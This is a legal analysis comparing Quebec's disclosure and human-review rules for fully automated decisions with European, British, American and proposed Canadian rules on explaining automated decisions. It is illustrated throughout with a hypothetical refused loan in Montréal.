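# Quebec's Disclosure Rules for Automated Decisions, Compared with European and American Explanation Rights

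## Quebec's rule and the terms needed to compare it

In Quebec, an organisation that uses only a computer system to make a decision about someone must tell them that the decision was fully automated, explain it if they ask, and let them put their case to an employee who can change it. Law 25, a 2021 reform of the province's two main privacy statutes, created these duties, which took effect on 22 September 2023. Section 12.1 of the private-sector act covers businesses, and section 65.2 of the Access Act covers public bodies. The Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) enforces both.

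The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, restricts many automated decisions. American law has long required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a program made the decision. A refused loan is a convenient example because the Quebec, European and American rules all bear on it.

### A refused loan in Montréal

Suppose a woman in Montréal applies to an online lender for a $10,000 loan. She enters her income ($48,000 a year), her existing debts ($19,000) and the time she has spent in her current job (four months), and she agrees to a credit check. The lender buys her credit score, 640, from a credit bureau. It then feeds all four figures into a model that its engineers built from records of past loans, and the model estimates a 14 per cent chance that she will default. The lender's software refuses anyone above 10 per cent. Within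 minutes, the lender emails her that it has declined her application, without any employee having looked at her file.

The figures are imaginary, but people do make complaints of this kind. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee cited media reports of people who could not get credit because of errors in their information. The witness wanted the federal privacy bill then under study to provide for human review, much as Quebec does. Press reports can show that such errors happen, but not how often.

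### Section 12.1, clause by clause

The private-sector act, whose full title is *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (LégisQuébec, 1993), sets out these duties in the three short paragraphs of section 12.1. The official online version of 11 December 2025 shows no amendments since Law 25 added them.

The section applies to any business that relies on personal information to reach "a decision based exclusively on an automated processing of such information". Personal information means information about a human being that could directly or indirectly identify that person. The applicant's income and debts plainly qualify. The 14 per cent estimate is a harder case because the model produced it, rather than the applicant providing it. In *Intelligence artificielle et protection des renseignements personnels* (2021), the regulator, the Commission d'accès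 à l'information, took the view that the existing definition already covers inferences about an identifiable person, but asked the government to make this explicit. *Transparence et vie privée* (2026), the regulator's five-yearly report on the province's privacy and access laws, again recommends a change, asking that the definition expressly include inferences drawn by profiling. If the estimate counts as personal information, the applicant can ask to see it along with the figures she typed in.

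The act does not define automated processing. The law firm Torys (2022) described it as anything from a simple yes-or-no test on one piece of information to the algorithms that recommend content or rank search results. On that reading, section 12.1 covers both a neural network and a one-line rule that refuses everyone with a score below 600. This breadth suits the regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, which had argued against any legal definition of AI. It thought the term covered too many different systems in a field changing too fast, and that a definition would be too narrow or too wide, or would soon become outdated. It preferred to regulate uses, such as automated decisions and profiling. It is difficult to say how much human involvement stops a decision from being "exclusively" automated, but the Montréal refusal does not raise that question because no employee was involved.

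Profiling is distinct from automated decision-making, though the two are easily confused. Section 8.1 defines it as collecting and using personal information "to assess certain characteristics of a natural person", such as their economic situation, health, work performance or interests. The lender's model does this when it estimates how likely the applicant is to default. A shop can also profile its customers to guess what they like, without accepting or refusing anyone. Automated decisions don't always involve profiling, since a city's software can refuse a parking permit simply because the address lies outside the zone. Section 12.1 applies only when there is a decision. Section 8.1 separately requires a business that collects personal information from people using technology that can profile them to tell them first about the technology and how to activate the profiling function.

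When section 12.1 applies, the business must tell the person that the decision was exclusively automated, even if she does not ask. It must do so no later than when it tells her the outcome. On the wording alone, the lender could meet this deadline with a sentence in the refusal email.

If she asks, the lender must tell her what personal information it used, which here means at least her income, debts, time in her job and credit score. It must also give "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision" and tell her that she has a right to have the personal information corrected.

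Other sections of the act partly support these duties. Section 11 requires a business to make sure that the information it uses to decide about someone is accurate and up to date at the time, and to keep that information for at least a year after the decision. The lender therefore cannot delete the applicant's figures right away and then claim it has nothing to show her. Section 28 gives people the right to correct information that is inaccurate, incomplete or equivocal, or that the business had no legal authority to collect. In a dispute over correction, the business normally has to prove that the information should stand, unless the person supplied it or consented to its communication. In the loan case, this exception seems to cover nearly all the information, since the applicant entered three of the figures and agreed to the credit check. That leaves the model's own estimate, if it is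 personal information at all, and a 14 per cent chance of default cannot be wrong in the same way as a debt figure. During the reform, the CAI acknowledged how hard it can be to show that an inference is inaccurate.

The last paragraph of section 12.1 is the basis for human review, because it requires that the person have an opportunity to submit observations to a member of staff "who is in a position to review the decision". The applicant might say that she has just paid off $8,000 of the debt, or that she left her previous job for a better one. An agent who can only read the refusal back to her would not satisfy this wording. She does not have to ask for an explanation before submitting her observations.

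The French text differs slightly from the English, in which the business itself renders the decision. In the regulator's unofficial consolidation, *Loi sur la protection des renseignements personnels dans le secteur privé* (Commission d'accès à l'information, 2023), the business uses personal information "afin que soit rendue une décision" (so that a decision may be rendered), which leaves open who renders it. Both versions cover the lender, but the difference might matter to a company that leaves the whole decision to an outside supplier's system and wants to argue that it made no decision.

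The lender must also consider section 19, parts of which are much older than section 12.1. It applies to businesses that extend credit and consult a report from what the act calls a personal information agent, in practice a credit bureau. Such a lender must tell people that they can see and correct the bureau's file, and how to do so. On request, it must also give them the content of the report and confirm that a refusal was based on it. These duties apply whether or not the decision is automated. For automated decisions, section 12.1 adds notice that a machine made the decision, an account of how the lender's own model assessed the data, and access to someone who can review the result.

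### The same scheme for public bodies

The private-sector act does not apply to public bodies, which have their own statute, LégisQuébec's *Accès aux documents des organismes publics* (1982), or the Access Act. Section 65.2 of that act repeats section 12.1 almost word for word, with "public body" in place of the business. A public body must give notice by the same deadline, provide the same three items on request, and give the person the same chance to submit observations.

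A provincial guide for civil servants, the Gouvernement du Québec's *Décision fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé de renseignements personnels*, gives examples of the decisions the government has in mind, including refusing a grant, a loan or a bursary, cancelling a contract, and rejecting a candidate for a job or a school place. If the Montréal applicant had applied to a public lending programme, she would have had the same rights under a different section. According to the guide, the information owed on request is meant to let the person understand the decision and the grounds for it.

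Some duties apply before a system makes any decisions. Both statutes require a privacy impact assessment, a written study of a project's effects on privacy, when an organisation acquires or develops an information system that handles personal information. The guide also recommends an algorithmic impact analysis for automated decisions, partly to avoid bias, but this is still not mandatory. The Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) asked for a mandatory analysis while the reform was before the legislature, and in 2026 it repeated the request for AI systems that make decisions about people.

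### From the 2020 consultation to Law 25

Most of section 12.1 appears, in a somewhat more demanding form, in principles that the CAI released for comment on 5 February 2020. The CAI invited industry, AI researchers and civil society groups to respond, and used their answers to prepare its brief on Bill 64, the government's reform.

One proposed principle would have required organisations to tell people, when collecting their information, that it would be used to make an automated decision. Section 12.1 lets organisations wait until the decision itself to tell them. Most respondents agreed with another proposed principle, a right to demand human review of the decision. The enacted version gives people an opportunity to submit observations to someone who could review the decision, which is slightly weaker than a right to have it reviewed.

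The change to the content of the explanation matters most for comparison with other laws. The CAI had proposed letting people obtain the most important factors and parameters behind a decision, the list of personal information used, and the logic of the automated mechanism. The legislature kept the factors, parameters and list, added "reasons", and left out the logic.

That omission corresponds to a distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. The lender could explain its system by publishing a page with these facts: the model takes four inputs, its engineers built it from past loans, and the software refuses anyone whose estimated risk exceeds 10 per cent. Every applicant would read the same page, so even if it were accurate and clear, the woman in Montréal would still not know whether her debts or her four months in the job had led to her refusal. From an explanation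 of the decision, she might learn that her short time in the job contributed most to the refusal and her credit score very little. She would not learn much about how the model treats other people, so the explanation would be of limited use to someone trying to find out whether the lender discriminates.

Section 12.1 calls for an explanation of the decision, since the factors it refers to are those "that led to the decision". The word "parameters" makes this slightly less clear, because in machine learning a parameter is a number inside the model and is the same for every applicant. But the CAI's proposal listed parameters and logic separately, which suggests that "parameters" was not meant to refer to the system's general workings. Respondents to the consultation made a similar distinction. They thought a regulator might need source code and training data, while a citizen might receive only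 a broad outline of how the system had reached the decision. Several respondents also worried about trade secrets.

According to *Laws and Regulations* (2022), published in Quebec's official journal, the Gazette officielle du Québec, the government introduced Bill 64 on 12 June 2020, the National Assembly passed it on 21 September 2021, and it received royal assent the next day. It is known as "Law 25" because it became chapter 25 of the statutes of 2021. Its provisions came into force in stages, and organisations had two years to prepare for sections 12.1 and 65.2.

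### The CAI as supervisor and as tribunal

Since a 2006 reform, the CAI has had an oversight division and an adjudicative division. The clause creating them is in the Commission d'accès à l'information's *Loi modifiant la Loi sur l'accès aux documents des organismes publics*. Law 25 put a vice-chair at the head of each division and required the vice-chair for oversight to have expertise in information technology.

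The CAI's oversight division checks whether organisations obey the law. It can issue orders, which a business may contest before the Court of Québec, and Law 25 also gave the CAI the power to impose fines. The adjudicative division hears disputes between a person and an organisation over access to personal information or its correction. It gives written reasons and can order the business to hand over or correct the data. Its findings of fact are final, but the losing side can appeal to the Court of Québec on questions of law or jurisdiction.

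If the Montréal lender refused to show the applicant the data it holds on her, or left her written request for access unanswered for 30 days, she could take the matter to the adjudicative division. If the lender never told any of its customers that its decisions were automated, that would seem to be more a matter for oversight. It is less clear where a dispute over the adequacy of the lender's stated reasons would go. The adjudicative division's jurisdiction extends to provisions "concerning access to or the rectification of personal information", and that wording does not clearly cover an inadequate explanation under section 12.1.

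### No ban and no opt-out

Neither section 12.1 nor section 65.2 prevents an organisation from fully automating a decision. The lender needs no special justification for automating its refusals, however much is at stake for the applicant. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, restricts fully automated decisions by default when they have legal or similarly significant effects.

The applicant also cannot opt out, because neither section contains a right to object. Some early commentary was unclear on this point. Torys, for example, wrote of consumer rights to "information and objection". One respondent to a consultation by the Commission d'accès à l'information had wanted a right to object at least to high-risk processing, and others wanted some functions, such as judging court cases, kept out of automated decision-making altogether. The Commission noted, while the bill was still pending, that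 the bill provided no right to object, and pointed to its own narrower recommendation that organisations should need express consent or legal authority to use sensitive personal information.

The closest thing to an opt-out in the private-sector act is the right to withdraw consent to the use of one's information. A loan applicant can use it to end her application, but not to have a loan officer decide it instead. Without her income and debts, the lender has nothing to assess, and section 9 lets a business refuse a customer who withholds information it needs to conclude the contract. She can deal with a person, if she asks to, only after the automated system has refused her.

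The regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, has since become less comfortable with this kind of law. In its 2026 report, it doubted that notices, consent and individual rights protect people enough from organisations that know far more than they do, and observed that procedural safeguards do more to legitimise a practice than to limit it. It recommended keeping the existing rules, strengthening several of them, and opening a public debate on whether the law should ban some uses of personal information.

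## The other laws, and which of them are in force

As of December 2026, a lender that automates refusals outside Quebec could be subject to the GDPR, the United Kingdom's rewritten version of it, or two American credit statutes from the 1970s. California and Colorado are due to add duties for many businesses on 1 January 2027. EU institutions have agreed to postpone much of the AI Act. Legislators have not yet agreed on proposed changes to the GDPR or on a replacement for Canada's federal privacy act.

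### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. It binds companies and public bodies established in the EU, as well as organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. It would cover the Montréal lender if the lender also offered loans to people in France.

Articles 13 to 15 require an organisation to give a person information about its use of her data. Article 13 applies when it collects the data from her, Article 14 when it gets the data from someone else, such as a credit bureau, and Article 15 when she asks to see what it holds. For automated decisions of the kind Article 22 restricts, all three require "meaningful information about the logic involved", whereas Section 12.1 does not mention the logic.

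Article 22 itself gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

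An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a statute, that statute sets the safeguards. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right to object. If it is a prohibition, a lender has to fit within an exception before it automates any refusals. If it is a right to object, the lender can automate freely until a customer complains, and most customers never will. The second reading has some support in the text, since the article appears among the individual rights, in a section whose heading begins with the right to object. But it makes the consent exception hard to understand, because there would be little point in requiring explicit consent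 to something that is allowed unless the person objects.

European data protection authorities treated Article 22 as a prohibition in their 2018 guidelines. The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that the prohibition applies even if the person never invokes it. Quebec's law doesn't prohibit automated decisions, so a lender there needs no exception to make them.

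A European lender would most naturally rely on the contract exception, but automation may not be "necessary" for a loan contract when a loan officer could read the file instead. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary if the organisation could reach the same goal by other effective and less intrusive means.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission tried to settle this question in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It proposed the package on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Its version of Article 22 replaced the opening right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of the conditions under which an organisation may make them. The three conditions were the same as before. The proposal also let an organisation use the contract exception even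 if a person could have made the decision.

EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. All three conditions would have stayed, so the new opening might have mattered mainly in doubtful cases, where a court has to decide whether automation is the rule or the exception. The change to the contract exception would have had a more immediate effect by removing the best argument against fully automated lending.

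The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, accepted only part of this. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a Council text that appeared to drop the Commission's redesign of Article 22. The Council presidency's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the compromise kept "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". But the presidency kept the Commission's point about contracts, in recital 38. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties by themselves.

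The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a leaked draft from June, contains a fuller version of this recital. Under it, an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could take it. If several automated systems would work equally well, the organisation should choose the least intrusive one. The lender would therefore have to compare automated systems with each other, but no longer with a loan officer.

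The same draft would also change the information rights. The Commission had wanted to let organisations refuse access requests from people who used them "for purposes other than the protection of their data". That could have let an organisation refuse a rejected applicant who wanted her file in order to sue for discrimination. The Council's draft refers instead to an abusive intention that the organisation can demonstrate, such as asking for data in the hope of being refused and then demanding compensation. Another change would excuse some small-scale businesses (the draft's example is a craftsman) from telling customers things they already know. This exemption is unlikely to help a lender, because it excludes businesses that process large amounts of personal data.

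The member states were due to settle their position in late June, but eight countries led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, by the Czech industry association AAVIT. The member states reached a common position on 21 October, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

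The European Parliament has not yet adopted its position, though Rudl expected it to do so in February 2027. A joint draft report from two of its committees came out in June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft from the civil liberties committee had proposed. Negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission can begin only after Parliament has a position, as White noted in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Until those negotiations finish, Article 22 applies as it has since 2018.

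### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, mostly regulates AI systems as products, but Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation. The right applies when a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, bases a decision on output from certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. If she asks, the deployer must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

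Annex III of the Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the model in the running case would probably count as high-risk. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so its relationship with Article 15 of the GDPR is rather unclear.

Article 86 and the Annex III rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. A proposal called the Digital Omnibus on AI would postpone the rules for high-risk systems. On 13 May 2026, representatives of the member states confirmed a compromise text that would set new dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*). Two parliamentary committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets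 green light*, 2026). The full Parliament still had to vote on it, and the Council still had to approve it formally.

The postponement's effect on Article 86 is not entirely clear. The postponement covers the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in the remedies section of a later chapter. A rejected applicant could therefore argue that her right to an explanation began in August 2026 as planned. The lender could answer that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed chapter. The lender's argument seems stronger, so an applicant would be unwise to count on Article 86 before December 2027.

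### The United Kingdom's reform

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as domestic law after it left the EU. Parliament replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which received royal assent on 19 June 2025. The new articles have been in force since 5 February 2026 and apply to both businesses and public bodies.

Under the new articles, an organisation can make fully automated decisions with significant effects on most of the grounds that allow it to use personal data, but it must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A restriction similar to the old one remains for decisions that use sensitive data.

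A British lender that used only income, debts, time in a job and a credit score would no longer need to show that automation was necessary for the contract. This makes the British rule closer to section 12.1 than to Article 22 of the GDPR, since the main protection comes from what the organisation does after it decides. One difference is that ministers can change the British scheme by regulation, for instance by specifying what counts as meaningful human involvement or as a significant effect.

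### American credit law

The United States has no general federal statute on automated decisions, but its anti-discrimination law contains the oldest duty to give reasons among the laws compared here.

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating against women and married people. In 1976 it extended the act to race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds, and required creditors to give rejected applicants a statement of reasons. This requirement was meant to make it harder for lenders to hide discriminatory reasons. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now administers, sets the detailed rules for this adverse action notice. The duty applies to anyone who regularly extends credit, from large banks to online start-ups.

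The slightly older Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), from 1970, applies to anyone who takes adverse action because of a consumer report, including insurers, employers and landlords as well as lenders. They must tell the person that they used a report and which company supplied it, and she can then see and dispute the report. Lenders must also disclose any credit score they used. Quebec's section 19, on lenders who consult a credit bureau, serves much the same purpose.

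Both statutes apply whether or not a machine made the decision. If the Montréal applicant had lived in Vermont, the lender would have had to give her reasons, but neither statute would have entitled her to know whether a model or a loan officer refused her, or to have a person reconsider the decision. ECOA would not have helped her if she had been refused a university place instead of a loan.

### California and Colorado in 2027

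California's privacy regulator, rather than its legislature, wrote the state's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). They are part of a larger set of regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act. The full set received final approval in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use ADMT for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT rules. They will have to give notice before using ADMT, let people opt out in some cases, and answer requests for information about how it reached a decision.

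California's regulations list lending, housing, education, employment and health care. They apply only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $27 million or personal information on 100,000 consumers or households. Even so, a loan refusal in Los Angeles would often fall outside the rules, because the state's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy statute. That statute covers most of what a consumer lender knows about an applicant.

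Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024 despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Many people called it the first comprehensive state law on AI. The act regulated high-risk AI systems in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that legislators later moved its effective date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026.

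Efforts to amend the substance of Colorado's 2024 act failed in 2025. Pressure continued from industry and from a federal administration that wanted to override state AI laws. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the replacement to a bipartisan committee set up in response to such concerns. The legislature passed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 9 May 2026, and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May. The 2024 act, which was then weeks from its starting date, will now never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

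Colorado's new law drops the duty to carry out impact assessments and other internal procedures. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), it focuses on disclosure to consumers, explanations after an adverse outcome, correction of data and meaningful human review. These requirements closely resemble those of section 12.1, but the Colorado law covers only "consequential" decisions and also includes those in which software materially influenced a human.

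SB 26-189 will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it. A challenge by xAI, an AI company founded by Elon Musk, was still pending in May 2026, when Davis Wright Tremaine published *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### Proposals in Congress to regulate AI, or to stop the states

The best-known U.S. federal bill is the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Its sponsors introduced it in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025, but neither chamber has passed it. It would require large companies to study the effects of the automated systems they use for important decisions and to report to the Federal Trade Commission. It would help regulators more than people who want an explanation of a decision, such as why a lender refused them a loan.

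More political effort has recently gone into limiting state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulation, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House followed with a proposal for legislation in March 2026.

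An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Only Congress or a court can set one aside, and neither had done so as of June 2026, according to GLACIS, a vendor that tracks state AI laws. Federal pressure may still have influenced Colorado's legislature, which narrowed its own law. A federal override might also reach California's ADMT rules, but ECOA and FCRA are federal laws and would stay in force unless Congress changed them.

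### Canada's third attempt at a federal law

Quebec's rules have no federal equivalent yet. The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which has governed commercial use of personal information since 2001, contains no provision specifically on automated decisions. The federal government has now tried three times to replace the act's privacy rules, as Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) recounts.

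The first bill, C-11 (2020–21), did not become law. The government introduced its successor, C-27, on 16 June 2022. C-27 would have required organisations to give a general account of automated systems that could have a significant impact on people, and to explain individual predictions, recommendations and decisions on request. It did not provide for human review. The bill also contained a separate statute on AI, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which attracted much of the criticism. C-27 was still before a House of Commons committee when it died with the prorogation of Parliament in January 2025.

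The federal government tabled Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. The bill would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act but, unlike its predecessor, includes no separate AI statute, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. Both bills require organisations to disclose their use of automated decision systems (DLA Piper, 2026), though Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* found that the new one changes the wording of the threshold. Canadian Government Executive's *Ottawa moves to modernize privacy rules for the AI era* describes the duty as still concerning significant matters, whereas Quebec's section 12.1 also covers trivial decisions.

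C-36 goes further than Quebec's law on one point. *A Comparison of the PPCDA, PIPEDA, Quebec's Privacy Act and PIPA* (Gittens, Poirier and colleagues, 2026) notes that C-36's definition of personal information expressly includes information "that is inferred about the individual". That wording would remove the doubt about whether the lender's 14 per cent estimate is the applicant's personal information.

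But she would probably not benefit from this. Neither PIPEDA nor its proposed replacement applies to activity within a province whose own private-sector law is substantially similar, and Quebec's law has that status. The federal act would matter more if she had gone to a bank, because the federal government regulates banks directly, or if her information had crossed a provincial border.

The bill would allow penalties of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For the most serious offences, a court could impose up to $25 million or 5 per cent. A new commission would enforce the act in place of the federal Privacy Commissioner. In Canadian Lawyer's *Bill C-36 mixes the old with the new in Canada's privacy overhaul* (2026), the Montréal privacy lawyer Antoine Guilmain called this a surprise and thought the new body would be much closer to the government.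 He was also sceptical of Law 25 as a model for Ottawa because he thought it had changed little in Quebec.

In the summer, the Parliament of Canada's page *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) showed Bill C-36 at second reading in the House of Commons, with no debate yet. When members returned on 21 September, the bill still had to go through committee and the Senate, according to Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026). If it passes, it may not take effect until about 2030. This estimate comes from Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026), which appears to take it from the law professor Michael Geist.

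### Status of each instrument

The table lists binding law first, then enacted rules that do not yet apply, then proposals. It gives the date of any status that comes from an earlier month.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Sectors | Kind of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | In force since 25 May 2018 | Nearly all, public and private | Information about the logic; prohibition with three exceptions; human intervention |
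| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | In force since 5 February 2026 | Nearly all, public and private | Information, representations, human intervention and contest |
| ECOA and Regulation B | In force; duty to give reasons dates from 1976 amendments | Credit | Reasons for a refusal, automated or not |
| FCRA | In force since 1971 | Credit, insurance, employment, housing | Notice that a report was used; access and dispute |
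| California ADMT regulations | In effect; ADMT compliance due 1 January 2027 | Lending (with a large exemption), housing, education, employment, health care | Notice, limited opt-out, information on request |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Enacted; due to apply from 1 January 2027, subject to litigation | Consequential decisions about consumers | Disclosure, explanation, correction, human review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Enacted; delay of high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 agreed in May 2026 | Most Annex III uses, including credit scoring | Explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements |
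| Digital Omnibus changes to Article 22 | Proposal; Parliament's position expected February 2027 | As for the GDPR | Same rights, with an easier contract exception |
| Canada's Bill C-36 | Proposal; awaiting second-reading debate in summer 2026 | Commercial activity under federal privacy law | Disclosure of automated decision systems |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Proposal; never passed by either chamber | Large companies making important decisions | Impact assessments, mainly for the regulator |
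| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Repealed before taking effect | High-risk AI systems | None in force |
| Canada's Bill C-27 | Dead since January 2025 | Commercial activity under federal privacy law | None in force |

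## Which decisions are covered

Section 12.1 applies to a decision "based exclusively on an automated processing" of personal information, but the act defines neither "decision" nor "exclusively". The provincial government's guide for public bodies, which explains section 65.2, breaks the same phrase into four yes-or-no questions. They do not bind the CAI or the courts, but the two sections are so similar that a business can reasonably use the questions too.

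### The Quebec government's four questions

The guide from the Gouvernement du Québec has public bodies check the following:

- Does the organisation make a decision about a natural person?
- Will the decision have effects on that person?
- Does the decision rest on the use of personal information?
- Does it rest exclusively on automated processing, without any human intervention that has real consequences for it?

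If the answer to any of these is no, section 65.2 does not apply.

The guide defines a decision broadly, to include choosing between possibilities and reaching a conclusion about a specific situation. The Montréal refusal is plainly a decision about a person. If the lender's managers raised the cut-off from 10 to 12 per cent, they would be making a decision about lending policy and would not owe every future applicant an explanation of it.

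The guide's examples include accepting an application as well as refusing one, so a lender that approves a loan automatically would also have to tell the customer that a machine made the decision. A customer who asked for $10,000 but was approved for only $6,000, for instance, might well want to know that.

The question about effects is harder to justify, since neither section 65.2 nor section 12.1 mentions effects. Perhaps the government thought that a conclusion with no consequences for anyone is not a decision. If the lender's software recalculated every existing borrower's risk overnight and nobody acted on the results, it would be odd to say that the lender had made thousands of decisions. On this reading, any effect is enough, even a $5 fee. However, the guide's examples are all fairly serious, and include effects on someone's finances or access to health services, so a public body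 could easily conclude that small effects do not count.

Whether a decision uses personal information is usually the easiest question to answer. The lender used four figures about the applicant. When a barrier stays down because a car park is full, the decision is also automated and affects the driver, but it uses no information about the driver.

### Small decisions, such as which advert to show

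Some compliance advice narrows the Quebec rule further by using the GDPR's threshold for a decision's effects. Termageddon's *Do you use the information collected for automated decision making*, a help page for businesses preparing privacy policies, defines automated decision-making as a decision without human involvement that could have legal or similarly significant effects. A business that used this definition to check its duties in Quebec would miss every decision with smaller effects.

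The mistake is understandable, because much of the reform does bring Quebec closer to the GDPR, as the law firm BLG's *Québec Privacy Law Reform* (2022) says. Caron's *Law 25*, a guide from an accounting firm, also says that the decision must affect the person, but its examples include classifying someone as well as granting or denying a service. This is closer to the government's question than to the European test.

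The difference matters most for decisions that companies make millions of times. Suppose the lender's website uses each visitor's browsing history to choose whether to show her an advert for a savings account or a loan. The software is choosing between options for an identifiable person, using her personal information, with no employee involved. As section 12.1 is worded, the lender would have to tell her that the choice was automated, explain it if she asked, and let her comment on it to a member of staff.

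The legislature probably did not want this, and advertisers certainly did not. IAB Canada's *Automated Processing/Artificial Intelligence Disclosures* (2022), an industry paper on section 12.1, called for pragmatic interpretation and for harmonised privacy rules across Canada. Under the government's question about effects, an advert for running shoes that the visitor scrolls past would not be covered, but a job advert or a discount that the software shows only to some people probably would be.

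A business that treats all trivial decisions as exempt takes a legal risk, because the act contains no such exception. It could defend its position only by citing a guide for public bodies and appealing to common sense. It is safer to assume that section 12.1 applies whenever software treats an identifiable person differently because of their data, and to find an inexpensive way to give notice.

### "Legal or similarly significant" effects under the GDPR

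Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to a decision that has legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affects her. A legal effect changes someone's rights or legal status, as when an agency denies her a benefit that the law provides or a company cancels her contract. The European authorities' 2018 guidelines treat other decisions as similarly significant if they seriously affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have long-lasting effects, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. A recital to the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the Montréal refusal would easily qualify.

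Most targeted adverts would not be covered, according to the same guidelines. There is an exception for some vulnerable people, such as someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing adverts for high-interest loans and falls further into debt. Whether an advert is covered therefore depends partly on the circumstances of the person who sees it, which a company may not know when its software chooses the advert.

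An effect can be significant even if it is temporary. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts, in a case that became public in August 2026. Some deactivations followed suspected fraud and others low customer ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, which had passed on the drivers' complaint, explained in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the decisions significantly affected drivers because they could not earn money through the platform while Uber blocked their accounts. It also cited "the complete absence of human intervention".

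Uber disputes part of this account. According to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Uber's appeal was still pending in October 2026, when the European Data Protection Board published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

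### When a credit score is itself the decision

Coverage is harder to determine when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this situation in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), its first judgment on Article 22.

*(Il)légalité de la prise de décision automatisée après SCHUFA* (De Cooman and Dejaer, 2024) describes the case of OQ, who applied for a loan in Germany. SCHUFA, a private credit bureau, gave the bank a score estimating how likely OQ was to meet future payments, and the bank refused the loan on that basis. OQ then asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it had used and to erase some that OQ believed to be wrong.

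SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but said that the specific data and their weights were trade secrets. It also argued that it only calculated scores and that its client, the bank, made the loan decision. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself a fully automated decision, given that the bank based its own decision largely on it.

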